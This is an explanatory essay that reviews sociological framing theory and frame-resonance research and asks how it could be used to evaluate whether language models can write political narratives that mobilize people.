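# Can Language Models Write Political Narratives That Mobilize People? Evaluation with Framing Theory

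## What makes a political frame resonate

Sociologists of social movements took up the term "frame resonance" in the 1980s to study why some movements' accounts of a problem catch on and others don't. A frame is an interpretation that selects and organizes events so that people see what is happening and what it means. Resonance is the degree to which a frame fits a particular audience well enough to win its support.

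The same question now arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can write a persuasive paragraph on almost any political subject in a few seconds. It is much harder to give a group of people an account of their situation that they adopt, repeat to their neighbours and act on for months while opponents attack it. We can't tell from a model's persuasive paragraphs whether it could do this. If one could, someone without an organization might be able to start a movement, whether beneficial or harmful.

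No published study appears to have scored model-written narratives on all the criteria that sociologists use for resonance, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from research on human movements, model-written text, attitudes, behaviour and what circulates online, and each kind covers only part of the question.

### Frames, stories and ideologies

The idea of a frame goes back to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who argued in the 1950s that people who interact need a shared sense of what kind of thing is happening between them. For example, two people holding hands at a table may be a couple, or one may be giving the other a manicure, and how we interpret the rest of the scene depends on which it is. Erving Goffman brought the idea into sociology with his 1974 book *Frame Analysis*. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the field, starts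 from his description of frames as "schemata of interpretation" with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them.

Researchers who study protest then narrowed the idea. Oliver and Johnston's *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* describes an early experiment that William Gamson and two colleagues published in 1982. Groups of strangers slowly realized that the organizers were manoeuvring them into making false statements on camera, for possible use in a lawsuit. The groups did not rebel until someone declared publicly that an injustice was under way. In 1986 Snow, Benford and two co-authors described how activists try to align a movement's frame with what potential supporters already believe, and in a 1988 chapter Snow and Benford asked why only some of these efforts resonate. Benford and Snow later counted 43 references to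 framing and movements in *Sociological Abstracts* for 1998, up from one in 1986.

A collective action frame is meant to move people to act together. The people who build one identify a problem and someone to blame for it, propose a remedy and give others a reason to join. The same facts can be framed in different ways. Suppose a town council is short of money and proposes to close the only public library. Three residents read the same council paper. One sees a sad but unavoidable saving, another sees a sensible end to a service that few people use, and the third sees the council taking something away from families who cannot afford books or a computer. A group of residents who want to stop the closure choose the third reading and start to build a campaign around it.

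A frame differs from a narrative, which Polletta and Chen define in *Narrative and Social Movements* as an account of events in the order they happened, told to make a point. A narrative has characters, a point of view, and a plot that leads to an ending with a moral. The library campaign might tell of an eleven-year-old who does her homework on the library's computers and arrives one evening to find a closure notice on the door. That narrative conveys the campaign's frame, but a table of visitor numbers by household income could convey the same frame without characters. Many gripping narratives also give people no reason to act.

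Stories have a persuasive advantage because, as Polletta and Chen explain, people expect to have to interpret them and so work to resolve their gaps. In an experiment by Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, readers who became more absorbed in a story reported beliefs closer to the ones it implied. They also circled fewer "false notes" when asked to mark every one in the text. In other experiments, stories with too explicit a message had no effect, so the homework story would probably work better without its last line about the council's cruelty.

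Ideology is broader and slower to change than either a frame or a narrative. Benford and Snow use the word for a fairly coherent and durable set of beliefs that shapes how someone approaches politics and everyday life. *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, part of Snow and Benford's exchange with Oliver and Johnston, calls ideology a cultural resource for framing. Activists select and emphasize strands of one or several ideologies, and the resulting frame is not simply a copy of any of them. Benford and Snow argue that a frame's novelty comes mostly from how its makers combine existing ideas and events.

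Oliver and Johnston give the clearest example of why frames should be distinguished from ideologies. Both sides of the American conflict over abortion used the language of civil rights. One side spoke of the fetus's right to life and the other of a woman's right to control a fundamental part of her life, so the same frame served opposed ideologies. A frame could also draw people with different ideologies to the same cause. In the library campaign, a socialist who believes in public services and a conservative who believes in local institutions could both put the poster in their window.

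The two pairs of sociologists also disagreed about where frames exist. Oliver and Johnston treat them as structures in individual minds, which people then modify through talk. Snow and Benford answer that the essence of a collective action frame lies in interaction, in the arguments activists have with one another, with opponents and with the press. This difference matters when the author of a text is outside the group. If Snow and Benford are right, the frame in a leaflet becomes the group's own only when members take it up, argue over it and change it. On either view, no one can judge resonance from the text alone, because a leaflet that fills a hall in one town may be ignored in the next.

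### What a movement's account has to do

Benford and Snow divide the work of building a collective action frame into three core tasks. The division is older than framing theory. In the annotated reading list for her course *Soc 924*, Pamela Oliver traces it to John Wilson's 1973 textbook on social movements and asks students whether later writers improved his ideas or just repackaged them.

Diagnostic framing means identifying the problem and who or what is responsible. People can agree on the problem and still disagree about who or what to blame. In the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, which Benford studied, peace groups all feared nuclear war but fought bitterly over whether its main cause was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both of the superpowers. People can also blame one party and direct their anger at another. In a survey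 that Benford and Snow cite, Dutch farmers held the European Union responsible for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government. The library campaigners could blame the national government for cutting the council's grant, but they decide to blame the council, which is refurbishing its own offices in the same year.

Prognostic framing means proposing a solution and a plan for achieving it. The diagnosis narrows the options. If the refurbishment is the cause, the obvious remedy is to postpone it, whereas a campaign that blamed the national government would have little reason to lobby the town council. Activists also have to allow for counterframing, their opponents' attempts to undermine their account. In 1989, Chinese students expected the state to call their democracy movement "counterrevolutionary" and "turmoil", so they worded their demands as reforms. The library campaigners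 expect the council to accuse them of wanting services without paying for them, so they bring a costed plan to shorten opening hours and delay the new offices by two years.

Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. Benford found four kinds of reason in the disarmament movement, which he called vocabularies of motive: how severe the problem is, how urgent it is, how likely action is to work (efficacy), and whether people have a duty to act (propriety). But the more activists stressed how terrible and how close nuclear war was, the less they themselves felt they could prevent it, and they compensated by emphasizing duty. A more alarming message therefore does not necessarily mobilize more people. The library campaigners can tell people that a closed library will never reopen and that the council votes in three weeks. It would also help to say that residents once saved the swimming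 pool by packing the public gallery, and that a town owes its children a place to read.

### Winning agreement and getting people to act

In 1984, the Dutch social psychologist Bert Klandermans distinguished consensus mobilization, which is winning agreement with a movement's view, from action mobilization, which is getting people who already agree to act. Framing theorists adopted the distinction, and Benford and Snow describe action mobilization as moving people "from the balcony to the barricades". Diagnosing a problem serves mainly consensus mobilization, proposing a solution serves both, and motivational framing serves mainly action mobilization.

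The gap between consensus and action mobilization can be wide, for reasons that have little to do with how well a text is written. Klandermans and Oegema, who studied the Dutch peace movement, give four reasons why people stay away from a mass demonstration. They may not sympathize with the movement, may never have received an invitation or appeal, may not be motivated to go, or may want to go but face some barrier. Suppose that two thousand people sign the library petition and sixty come to the council meeting. A better leaflet might win over some of the unsympathetic and motivate some of the others, but it would not help a parent with no babysitter or reach a street where nobody delivered it. *Consensus and Action Mobilization* (Klandermans, 2022) lists mobilization channels, social networks and the perceived costs and benefits of taking part alongside persuasive communication. A researcher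 who asks readers whether they agree with a text measures a step towards consensus mobilization but learns little about whether they will act.

### Credibility

Benford and Snow attribute differences in resonance to two factors, a frame's credibility and its salience to the people the movement wants to reach. Each factor has three criteria. For most of the six, they hypothesize that the more fully a frame meets the criterion, the more it resonates, but they give no weights or rule for combining the criteria.

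Frame consistency is agreement among a movement's beliefs and claims, and between what the movement says and what it does. Benford and Snow's main example is again China in 1989. Ordinary citizens joined the students in large numbers partly because the students' conduct at Tiananmen Square matched their public statements, while state leaders' policies did not match their own. By contrast, the American anti-abortion group Operation Rescue spoke of nonviolent direct action but used tactics that broke with the traditional principles of nonviolence, which made wider support less likely. The library campaign would be similarly inconsistent if it promised to defend all public services and then proposed to pay for the library by cutting a bus route. A leaflet without contradictions can still belong to an inconsistent campaign, because the criterion also covers conduct. Benford and Snow note that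 little research had examined frame consistency, and Polletta and Chen doubt that logical consistency matters much when a frame is presented as a story.

A frame has empirical credibility if its audience can point to events that seem to support it, whether or not the frame is true. In 1989 the Chinese students could point to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union as a sign that similar reforms were possible at home. Benford and Snow also discuss Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft trailing behind a comet would carry them to heaven. The members saw the comet as evidence, but hardly anyone else could, and Benford and Snow suggest that some movements stay small for this reason.

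A false claim can still be credible, as in the library campaign. Everyone in town can see the scaffolding on the council offices, so the claim that the council is spending the library's money on itself looks well supported. If the refurbishment money comes from a special grant that the council may not legally spend on anything else, the campaign's central claim is false, but its empirical credibility stays the same, at least until someone explains the grant in a way that people believe. The council's account, that rising pension costs caused the shortfall, may be true, but residents can't see any evidence for it around town. A fact-check that finds the leaflet false therefore doesn't show that the leaflet will fail.

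Articulator credibility is how trustworthy or expert the person or organization presenting a frame seems to the audience. Peace groups in the disarmament movement invited former members of the defence establishment to speak, among them Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, because audiences would be more likely to believe a warning about nuclear weapons from insiders. At the library meeting, the audience will more readily believe a librarian who retired after thirty years at the desk than a café owner whose lease depends on the building, even if they read out the same speech. This criterion therefore depends very little on the text. The writer of a message also need not be the person who appears to be speaking, so a ghostwriter, human or machine, can benefit from the speaker's credibility.

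### Salience

Centrality is how important the frame's values and beliefs are in the audience's lives. People rank their values, and an appeal to one near the top should move them more than an appeal to one they hold only mildly. Benford and Snow give the example of conservative Protestants' organized opposition to pornography, though they call this support indirect and say that nobody had directly tested how much centrality matters beside other factors. In the library campaign, defenders could talk about the building's 1930s brickwork, which many residents like but few would give up an evening for. Most parents in town would give up an evening for their children's schooling, so an appeal to schooling should move them more.

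Experiential fit, which the literature calls experiential commensurability, is whether a frame matches the audience's everyday experience. A message can lack this fit even when it appeals to a value the audience holds dear. Benford and Snow cite a study of Czech women after the end of communism. In the 1980s, these women were exhausted by combining paid work with housework and faced discrimination in their jobs, under a state that imposed women's employment in the name of equality. When feminists offered frames about equality in the 1990s, many women associated them with what they had just escaped. In the library town, parents who queue for the computers on Saturdays will recognize the campaign's picture, but commuters who leave at seven and have not borrowed a book in ten years will not, however much they care about education.

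A frame has narrative fidelity, which many researchers call cultural resonance, when it fits the stories and myths of the audience's culture. Unlike experiential fit, it can rest on stories about people long dead. The Chinese students of 1989, for example, chose forms of protest that fitted traditional Chinese stories of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community. In the library town, older families tell how quarry workers each gave a day's wage to build the first reading room. A campaign that presents the closure as the council selling off what the quarrymen paid for would fit that story. Families on the new estate never heard it, so the same message would only inform them about local history.

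Fidelity also has a drawback, which Polletta and Chen describe. Audiences understand a new story through stories they have heard before, so one that departs too far from the familiar seems strange or unbelievable. Yet activists often need new stories because they want to overturn what everyone takes for granted. A writer who aimed only for fidelity would end up telling people what they already think.

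### Language models and capability tests

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, from which it learns facts, styles, arguments and many familiar stories, and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A user can ask for a leaflet against closing a library, addressed to parents of young children, and get one in seconds. Current models can also search the web, operate other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a user could have one revise a campaign's messages as replies come in.

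A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, and companies use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs or whether to release it. Evaluators want to know what a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to get the behaviour out of it, which may be much more than it does in ordinary use.

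## How well the theory predicts support for human movements

Scoring a model's political writing on the six criteria makes sense only if different people give the same frame roughly the same scores, and if frames with higher scores win more support. Benford and Snow drew mostly on studies of individual movements, so we can't take either condition for granted.

William Gamson raised the scoring problem in 1975, soon after Goffman's *Frame Analysis* came out, when he asked whether anyone could teach "a conscientious clod" to do this kind of analysis, the way an ordinary graduate student can learn to run a survey. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) conceded that his field still had essentially no operational definitions, meaning instructions precise enough for other researchers to apply and test. Researchers had mostly been naming frames, and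 he listed dozens of examples, including a "killer drunk" frame, a "wild boys" frame and a "devil's bargain" frame. He also admitted that they had failed to show that collective action frames affect mobilization at all.

### What protesters repeat in their own words

In *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (2016), Pauline Ketelaars devised a measure of resonance that someone without special skill could probably learn. She compared what the organizers of a demonstration had written with the reasons demonstrators gave for coming. A point resonated more when more demonstrators made it in their own words.

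Ketelaars's data cover 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. Sixteen were against austerity, and the rest concerned the environment, discrimination or the political system. She and two colleagues broke each demonstration's official platform into separate claims, which gave them 583 frame components. Researchers had handed out more than 20,000 postal questionnaires at the demonstrations, and about 30% came back. She used responses from the 5,495 people who answered all three open questions: why they took part, who or what was to blame, and what should be done.

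Six coders then split the answers into single statements and checked each one against the organizers' list, allowing for different wording. For example, the organizers of a women's march called for education to change attitudes towards women, and the coders counted a marcher's answer, "Address the issues in schools", as repeating the point.

Ketelaars had two people code a tenth of the sample and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8 and accept about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The coders reached 0.93 on how many statements an answer contained, but only 0.72 on how many of those statements matched the organizers' claims. They reached 0.84 on whether a claim concerned the audience's daily life. This question is close to the criterion of experiential fit, so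 the result is encouraging for scoring texts on that criterion.

On average, 13% of respondents mentioned a component about daily life, such as the claim that students shouldn't have to pay more to study. For other components, such as the claim that education is the motor of a knowledge-based economy, the average was 7%. The ratio between the two is smaller, about 1.4 to 1, in a regression that controls for the component's prominence, the platform's length, the issue and the country. Both results support experiential fit.

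The differences for blame were larger. When organizers blamed a specific person, party or organization, 35% of respondents did the same. The figure was 22% when they blamed a general actor such as "banks" or "the media", and 13% when they blamed an abstract cause such as "the economic system". Specific blame was the strongest frame quality that Ketelaars tested. It belongs to what Benford and Snow call diagnostic framing but is not one of their six criteria, so a scorecard limited to those six would omit it.

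Respondents were also much more likely to repeat prominent claims. 49% repeated a claim from the demonstration's title or main slogans, compared with 13% for the secondary claims. This measure doesn't show whether someone who repeated a slogan was persuaded by it, had already agreed with it for years, or simply remembered it from a banner.

It also shows that marchers' reasons often differ from their organizers'. No respondent mentioned 15% of the components of the platforms, and about half of the statements respondents wrote matched nothing in them. If even people who gave up part of a day to march have so many reasons of their own, a reader's agreement with a leaflet is a poor guide to what that reader would tell a neighbour about the cause.

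Ketelaars illustrates her results with two Dutch student protests against the same cuts to higher education, held eight months apart by largely the same organizers. In Amsterdam, the organizers focused on the national economy and blamed the government and politics in general. In The Hague, they added that students would no longer be able to afford internships, time abroad or a year on the board of a student society, and they blamed the Christian Democrats and the responsible state secretary, Halbe Zijlstra, by name. The average component resonated with 12.5% of protesters in The Hague and 8.7% in Amsterdam. The economic claims resonated little in both cities, at 3.2%. But the figures for blame were close, at 24% against 22%, and a new government had taken office between the two protests, so more than the framing had changed.

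Ketelaars surveyed only people who had already turned out, which is the study's main limitation. In the library campaign, this would mean surveying the sixty residents at the council meeting but none of the others who signed the petition. She therefore cannot tell whether a frame brought anyone onto the street or whether the protesters already held the organizers' views before the campaign began. The project also covered only events that researchers expected to draw at least two thousand people, which leaves out campaigns that failed to draw many people.

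Ketelaars thinks that frames that don't appeal to protesters probably wouldn't appeal to anyone else either. That is plausible for most of her examples, but organizers write for several audiences at once. The students may have mentioned the knowledge economy to appeal to ministers and newspapers, in which case the protesters' indifference to it is weak evidence that it failed.

### Arguments for women's votes and women jurors

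To learn whether frames help a movement form, researchers need cases where no movement formed. *Stirring Up Suffrage Sentiment* (McCammon, 2001) draws them from the history of American women's suffrage. Nearly every state eventually had a suffrage association, but some got one in 1867 and others decades later. Holly McCammon used more than 650 accounts of the campaigns to record, for each state and year from 1866 to 1914, whether an association formed and which arguments suffragists had made there in public the year before.

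She distinguished two arguments. The justice argument held that women were citizens like men, with the same right to vote. The expediency argument held that women would bring special skills to politics from their work as mothers and housekeepers. One suffragist said that housekeeping now took women to the laundry, the grocery and the dairy, and that women who asked for the vote were only following housekeeping to the polls.

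Associations were more likely to form where suffragists had argued from expediency. The justice argument made no detectable difference. McCammon found the same pattern in the East, the South and the West, though the expediency result only just reached statistical significance in the West. She attributes the pattern to a firm belief among many Americans of the time that public life was for men and the home for women. The justice argument contradicted this belief directly, while the expediency argument blurred the line between public life and the home.

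This looks like good evidence for narrative fidelity, although McCammon had no measure of what potential members in each state believed. Her explanation that one argument worked because it fit their culture is therefore an interpretation. Suffragists may also have used the expediency argument in places where they sensed that people were ready to listen.

A later study, Lyndi Hewitt and McCammon's *Explaining Suffrage Mobilization* (2004), sorted the arguments more finely and looked at how fast state organizations gained members between 1892 and 1919. Membership grew where suffragists used a reform frame, in which women would use the vote to improve society. The justice frame again had no effect, and neither did a home-protection frame, in which women needed the vote to defend their families. Home protection failed even though it fit traditional beliefs, so a scorer who rewarded familiarity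 alone would have overrated it. Hewitt and McCammon concluded that an effective frame fits the culture but also opposes something in it, covers a range of issues and neutralizes the other side's counterframes.

McCammon then studied a different audience, state legislators. Many states kept women off juries even after they won the vote, and women's organizations had to persuade legislators to change the law. In *Beyond Frame Resonance* (2009), she reports that legislators were more likely to agree when campaigners presented the exclusion as a serious and broad problem, gave a clear rationale for their demand and backed it with concrete evidence. Neither the status of the people making the argument nor the quantity of framing predicted success.

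The result on evidence gives some support to empirical credibility, although a fact cited in a petition is not quite the same as scaffolding that everyone in town can see. The result on status goes against articulator credibility. I wouldn't generalize from legislators to the public, though, because legislators have to think about votes and parties as well as who is speaking.

### Experiments that change only the wording

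In survey experiments, researchers assign the wordings at random, so the results don't depend on activists choosing arguments to suit the place. The sociologists Irene Bloemraad, Fabiana Silva and Kim Voss have run several such experiments with registered voters in California. *Framing the Case for Supporting Immigrants* (McCorkell and Hinkley, 2019), a policy brief from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the early ones.

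In May 2013, the sociologists asked voters whether undocumented immigrants who passed a background check should get permanent legal status and a path to citizenship. Some voters saw only the question, while others first read a sentence that gave an argument on each side about human rights, the economy or family. The family version, for example, contrasted deporting parents with keeping families together.

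Support for a path to citizenship ranged from 53.5% to 58.5% depending on the wording, a much smaller gap than the one between liberals (78%) and conservatives (32%). The family wording raised support among conservatives, especially conservative women, and the human rights wording lowered it among moderates. The economic wording had no significant effect on any group, although economic claims are very common in the public debate about immigration.

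These results fit the idea that resonance depends on both the frame and the audience. They also fit centrality, assuming that family ranks high among conservatives' values. But the experiment shows which topic of argument helps the immigrants' cause when voters read both sides. A movement's own leaflet would not include the case for deportation, so its effect may differ.

The later experiments fit the theory less well. Voters read short descriptions of a woman in difficulty, such as one who was going hungry or who was seriously ill without access to health care. Some voters first read a sentence saying that such situations violate civil rights, while others read that they violate human rights or American values. The voters felt much more warmly about civil rights than about American values, but they were less willing to support government action when they had read about civil rights.

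*Frame Backfire* (Silva, Bloemraad and Voss, 2025) reports the full results from two surveys, which together reached roughly 7,500 voters according to JBHE's *Framing Contemporary Social Inequities as "Civil Rights" Issues Decreases Public Support* (2025). Respondents mostly understood civil rights as a matter of equal treatment, yet calling a problem a civil rights issue lowered support even when the problem was unequal treatment. The effect therefore can't be explained by respondents thinking that hunger was the wrong topic for the term. White resentment can't fully explain it either, because the effect appeared among Black, Latino and white respondents, among liberals and conservatives, and when the person in need was white.

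Silva and her co-authors suggest that the phrase reminds people of the civil rights movement of the 1960s. A present-day hardship looks minor beside that idealized struggle, and the people complaining about it look less admirable. If they are right, a frame can lose support because it appeals to a value and a story that people cherish.

However, the researchers changed only a two-word phrase in a sentence attributed to "some people", and voters answered straight away. Real campaigners would have had months to explain what a hungry woman's case has in common with the marches of the 1960s. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against predicting a frame's resonance from the popularity of its values, but weaker evidence about what a sustained campaign could achieve.

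### Resonance as another name for success

The most serious objection to the criteria as a measuring instrument is that they are circular, because we can decide whether a story met them after seeing whether it worked. A defender of the criteria could say that the civil rights wording lacked narrative fidelity because the story it called up did not fit today's hardships, but would surely have predicted the opposite before seeing the results. Similarly, we can say that the story of the quarrymen resonated if the library stays open and that it didn't if the library closes, but either way we learn nothing about the story that we could use next time.

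In 1997, Benford criticized researchers in his own field, writing that they tended to start from a movement that had mobilized people, work backwards to the frames its activists had used, and assume that those frames had caused its success. He wrote that the field lacked studies of frames that had failed. Simona Giorgi's 2017 review of framing research, *The Mind and Heart of Resonance*, found that most studies still inferred resonance after the fact.

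The studies above avoid circular reasoning to different degrees. Ketelaars measured resonance from the protesters' answers and coded the qualities of the claims separately, so her result could have come out the other way. McCammon recorded arguments in years when nothing formed as well as in years when something did, and one of her two arguments failed. Silva and her co-authors found a clear case of failure under random assignment. So Benford's complaint about missing failures is partly out of date.

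The explanation remains circular because McCammon identified a widespread belief that would account for the difference between her two arguments but did not measure it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring each text before anyone sees the audience's response, and by keeping the scores even if the response doesn't match them.

### Money, organizers and who gets heard

Another criticism is that framing theorists give ideas too much credit relative to power. Steve Valocchi studied how integration became the main goal of the American civil rights movement, and argued that political conflict and resources did much to determine which ideas prevailed. On this view, a frame may look resonant because the groups promoting rival frames lost their funding or their freedom to organize.

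McCammon's suffrage study tested arguments and resources together and found that both mattered. In 1895, Susan B. Anthony and Anna Howard Shaw lectured across Nevada and urged their audiences to organize, and soon afterwards a group in Reno founded the state association. Across the country, help from the national movement, in the form of speakers, literature or money, predicted new associations more strongly than the expediency argument did. Both factors were recorded as yes or no for each state in each year, and the coefficients were 3.07 for help and 1.86 for the argument.

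McCammon also checked whether the expediency argument worked only when political conditions were favourable or resources were plentiful, and found no sign that it did. She concluded that framing has an effect of its own. That is a fair reading, though framing is hard to separate completely from resources, because arguments reach people through resources such as speakers and leaflets. For someone with a language model and no organization, the suffrage record suggests that good arguments would help but would not replace visiting organizers.

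Power also affects who can use which kind of message. Polletta and Chen give the example of a judge who expects women in a discrimination case to tell their own stories, because that is the usual way to testify about discrimination. But individual stories may not be able to document the discrimination, and the women might need statistics instead. Their frame could meet all six criteria and still fail because the court expects a form of evidence that doesn't suit their claim.

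### Ambiguity and emotion

Framing theorists have usually assumed that clear, coherent frames work best, but Polletta and Chen object that researchers have asserted this more often than they have tested it. Their best example of a persuasive frame with a gap in its logic comes from the 1990s campaign for American welfare reform. Advocates argued that welfare caused poverty by making recipients dependent on the state. The logic is surprising, but Polletta and Chen argue that it made sense to audiences who had heard many stories about addiction, especially among Black women, and who saw "dependence" as a character flaw.

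A scorer looking for logical gaps would have marked that frame down. In the jury campaigns, however, a clear rationale helped. Both findings could hold if legislators weighing a bill want reasons spelled out, while people listening to a story prefer to supply some of the meaning themselves. But none of these studies compared a clear and an ambiguous version of the same frame.

Emotion is harder to fit into Benford and Snow's criteria, which mostly concern beliefs, experience and trust. A scorer could give a frame high marks without considering whether it makes anyone angry or hopeful. Giorgi separates cognitive resonance, which appeals to what an audience believes and understands, from emotional resonance, which appeals to its feelings and aspirations. She opens with the 2016 American presidential campaign, in which commentators dismissed many of Donald Trump's proposals as unfeasible but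 a large share of voters identified with him anyway.

Anger may explain why specific blame did so well in the protest surveys. Gamson, whom Ketelaars quotes, argued that people who blame impersonal forces learn to tolerate their suffering, but those who blame the selfish acts of an identifiable group almost certainly feel angry at the injustice. Ketelaars did not measure emotion, so this remains a plausible guess.

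The sociologists Terence McDonnell, Christopher Bail and Iddo Tavory go further and argue that an idea resonates when people use it to work through a problem they face. If so, a message that only repeats what people already know would do little for them, which is consistent with the failure of the home-protection frame. Resonance could also grow or fade as circumstances change, and a single survey or reading of a leaflet could not detect that.

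### Which criteria have support of their own

The six criteria differ a good deal in how much evidence they have beyond studies of single movements.

| Criterion | Evidence from comparisons and experiments | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential fit | Protesters repeat claims about daily life more often (Ketelaars) | Supported among people who already protest |
| Empirical credibility | Concrete evidence helped to persuade legislators (*Beyond Frame Resonance*) | Some support, from one kind of audience |
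| Narrative fidelity | Expediency arguments preceded new associations (McCammon), but home protection did not bring in members (*Explaining Suffrage Mobilization*) | Mixed |
| Centrality | A family wording moved conservatives (McCorkell and Hinkley), but a popular value backfired (Silva and colleagues) | Mixed |
| Articulator credibility | Speakers' status made no difference with legislators (*Beyond Frame Resonance*) | Rests on case studies, with one result against it |
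| Frame consistency | No direct test in these studies | Rests on case studies |

Experiential fit is the easiest criterion to defend including in a measure, because coders can agree on it and it predicts something that protesters do. The case for including specific blame is at least as strong, although it is not on the original list. Scores for narrative fidelity and centrality need testing on the intended audience, since a scorer who relied on what people say they value would have recommended the civil rights wording. These studies also don't show how to weight the criteria, because none of the researchers tested all six together.

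## What analysis of model-written political text shows

Much of the research on model-written political text involves no audience. Researchers compare the text with human writing or have coders label what it contains, which costs less than a survey and covers far more text. These methods can show whether the text contains elements of a resonant frame, such as a culprit or a detail from daily life, but not whether the frame would resonate, because that depends on how readers respond.

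### Writing to a frame on request

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) tested whether a model can write text that uses a frame when given only the frame's name. They used ten frames, including "us vs. them", "strict father" and "nurturing parent". The last two come from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people think of the nation as a family, so their ideas about good parents shape their politics. In the strict father frame, an authority keeps order through discipline, while in the nurturing parent frame, it protects people and helps them grow.

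The researchers asked GPT-4 and four small open models, all from 2023, for an original story, a Bible passage or a science-fiction plot that evoked each frame. Two annotators judged 270 texts and agreed on 88% of them, and a third annotator settled the rest. GPT-4 evoked the right frame in 90% of its texts, and the weakest small model did so in 55%. Across the five models, 88% of the original stories evoked the right frame, compared with 61% of the texts taken from existing books.

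About a third of the successful texts from existing books contained invented details. For example, Mistral-7B wrote that Iain M. Banks's novel *Use of Weapons* features an artificial intelligence that has a "strict father morality matrix" and purges a chaotic society. The novel has no such character, but the passage still evokes the frame. A model can therefore evoke the right frame while getting facts wrong, as the library campaign could with its claim about the council offices.

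These frames are also broader than collective action frames. In one story, a father threatens to ground his daughter for a month because she is late for dinner. The story clearly evokes the strict father frame, but it doesn't blame anyone for a public problem or give anyone a reason to act. Even the models of 2023 could usually write text that fit a named outlook, but this is a small part of writing for a movement.

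Recognizing a frame depended more on the model. Asghari and Nenno asked several Llama models to give a percentage for how much a text evoked each of the two parenting frames, and counted 80% or more as a yes. They gave the models no examples and had first removed giveaway words such as "strict". Llama-3-70B recognized all 16 strict father texts and all 20 nurturing parent texts, but it also wrongly or debatably found a frame in about 15% of the unrelated texts. The older and smaller Llama-2-7B found the nurturing parent frame in 62% of the unrelated texts, which would make it useless as a judge.

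### Looking for the frame inside the model

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. Asghari and Nenno looked for the two parenting frames in these numbers in a version of Llama 3 that has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

They first used causal tracing. They prompted the model with a sentence that began by naming the strict father frame and ended with "misbehavior is met with", and the model completed it with "punishment". For the nurturing parent frame, it wrote "empathy". They then replaced the numbers for the frame's name with random noise, so that the model no longer gave the right word, and restored the original numbers for one token at one layer at a time. The model gave the right word again when they restored the end of the frame's name in the early layers, or the last token of the prompt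 in the later layers. This suggests that the model builds up information about the frame at its name and then passes it to the last token, where it chooses the next word.

Next they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell strict father stories from unrelated ones using only the numbers at layer 17. They scored the probe with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that most studies of automated coding also use.

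F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a model's flags that are right, and recall, the share of the expert's cases that the model finds. Suppose an expert reads 100 leaflets about the library and finds that 20 of them blame the council. A model flags 25 leaflets as blaming the council, and 15 of those are among the expert's 20. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Accuracy would overstate how well this model does, since it is right about 85 of the 100 leaflets, but a model that never flagged anything would be right about 80 and have an F1 of 0.

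Using just one of the 4,096 numbers, the probe reached an F1 of 0.81 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturing parent on texts not used to train it, but the test set had only about 16 texts for each frame. Every strict father text contained the word "father", and "discipline" was the next most common word. Asghari and Nenno acknowledge that the probe may have picked up a shortcut such as "punishment" or "authority" instead of the frame.

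The causal tracing is better evidence than the probe because the researchers intervened and saw the output change, though only for one sentence per frame. To show that the model uses the number they found when it writes, they would have to raise or lower that number and see whether the stories became more or less strict. They leave this for future work. Even that test would only tell us about the model, and a frame that is easy to find inside a model may not affect readers at all.

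### Too much alike

*The Algorithmic Caricature* (Gunjan, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) is the largest comparison of model-written and human political text. It compares two whole collections of posts. The first has about 1.2 million posts on nine crises, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the Black Lives Matter (BLM) protests of 2020. ChatGPT wrote the second, 567,000 posts about the same events, from prompts that described the event and sometimes gave it a political role to adopt. The paper calls the first collection "observed" rather than human because some of those posts may come from bots.

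They compared the two groups' emotion using automatic scores for sentiment, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and toxicity, from 0 to 1. They compared structure by measuring length and punctuation, and looked for the words that most distinguished one group from the other. To compare events, they used the absolute difference between the two groups' averages on a measure, which they call the Caricature Gap. For sentiment, the gap was 0.36 for the Capitol attack and 0.21 for the BLM protests.

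| Measure | Capitol, observed | Capitol, ChatGPT | BLM, observed | BLM, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.29 |
| Spread of sentiment (standard deviation) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Average toxicity | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Average length in words | 23 | 22 | 26 | 22 |
| Spread of length (standard deviation) | 52 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

ChatGPT's posts were more negative than real posts for every event except the end of the constitutional right to abortion. Its posts about the Capitol attack were twice as toxic as real ones, but its posts about the BLM protests had almost no toxicity. Large errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so average toxicity over all nine events was nearly the same for ChatGPT's posts and real ones. ChatGPT's posts also varied much less in length. Nearly all its posts about the Capitol attack had about 22 words,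 while real ones ranged from a few words to long tirades.

Gunjan and colleagues argue that the gaps are wider for fast-moving, decentralized events than for formal ones, but their figures support this only loosely. The sentiment gap was widest for the 2024 presidential election, and the length gap was widest for the midterms, which they describe as comparatively routine.

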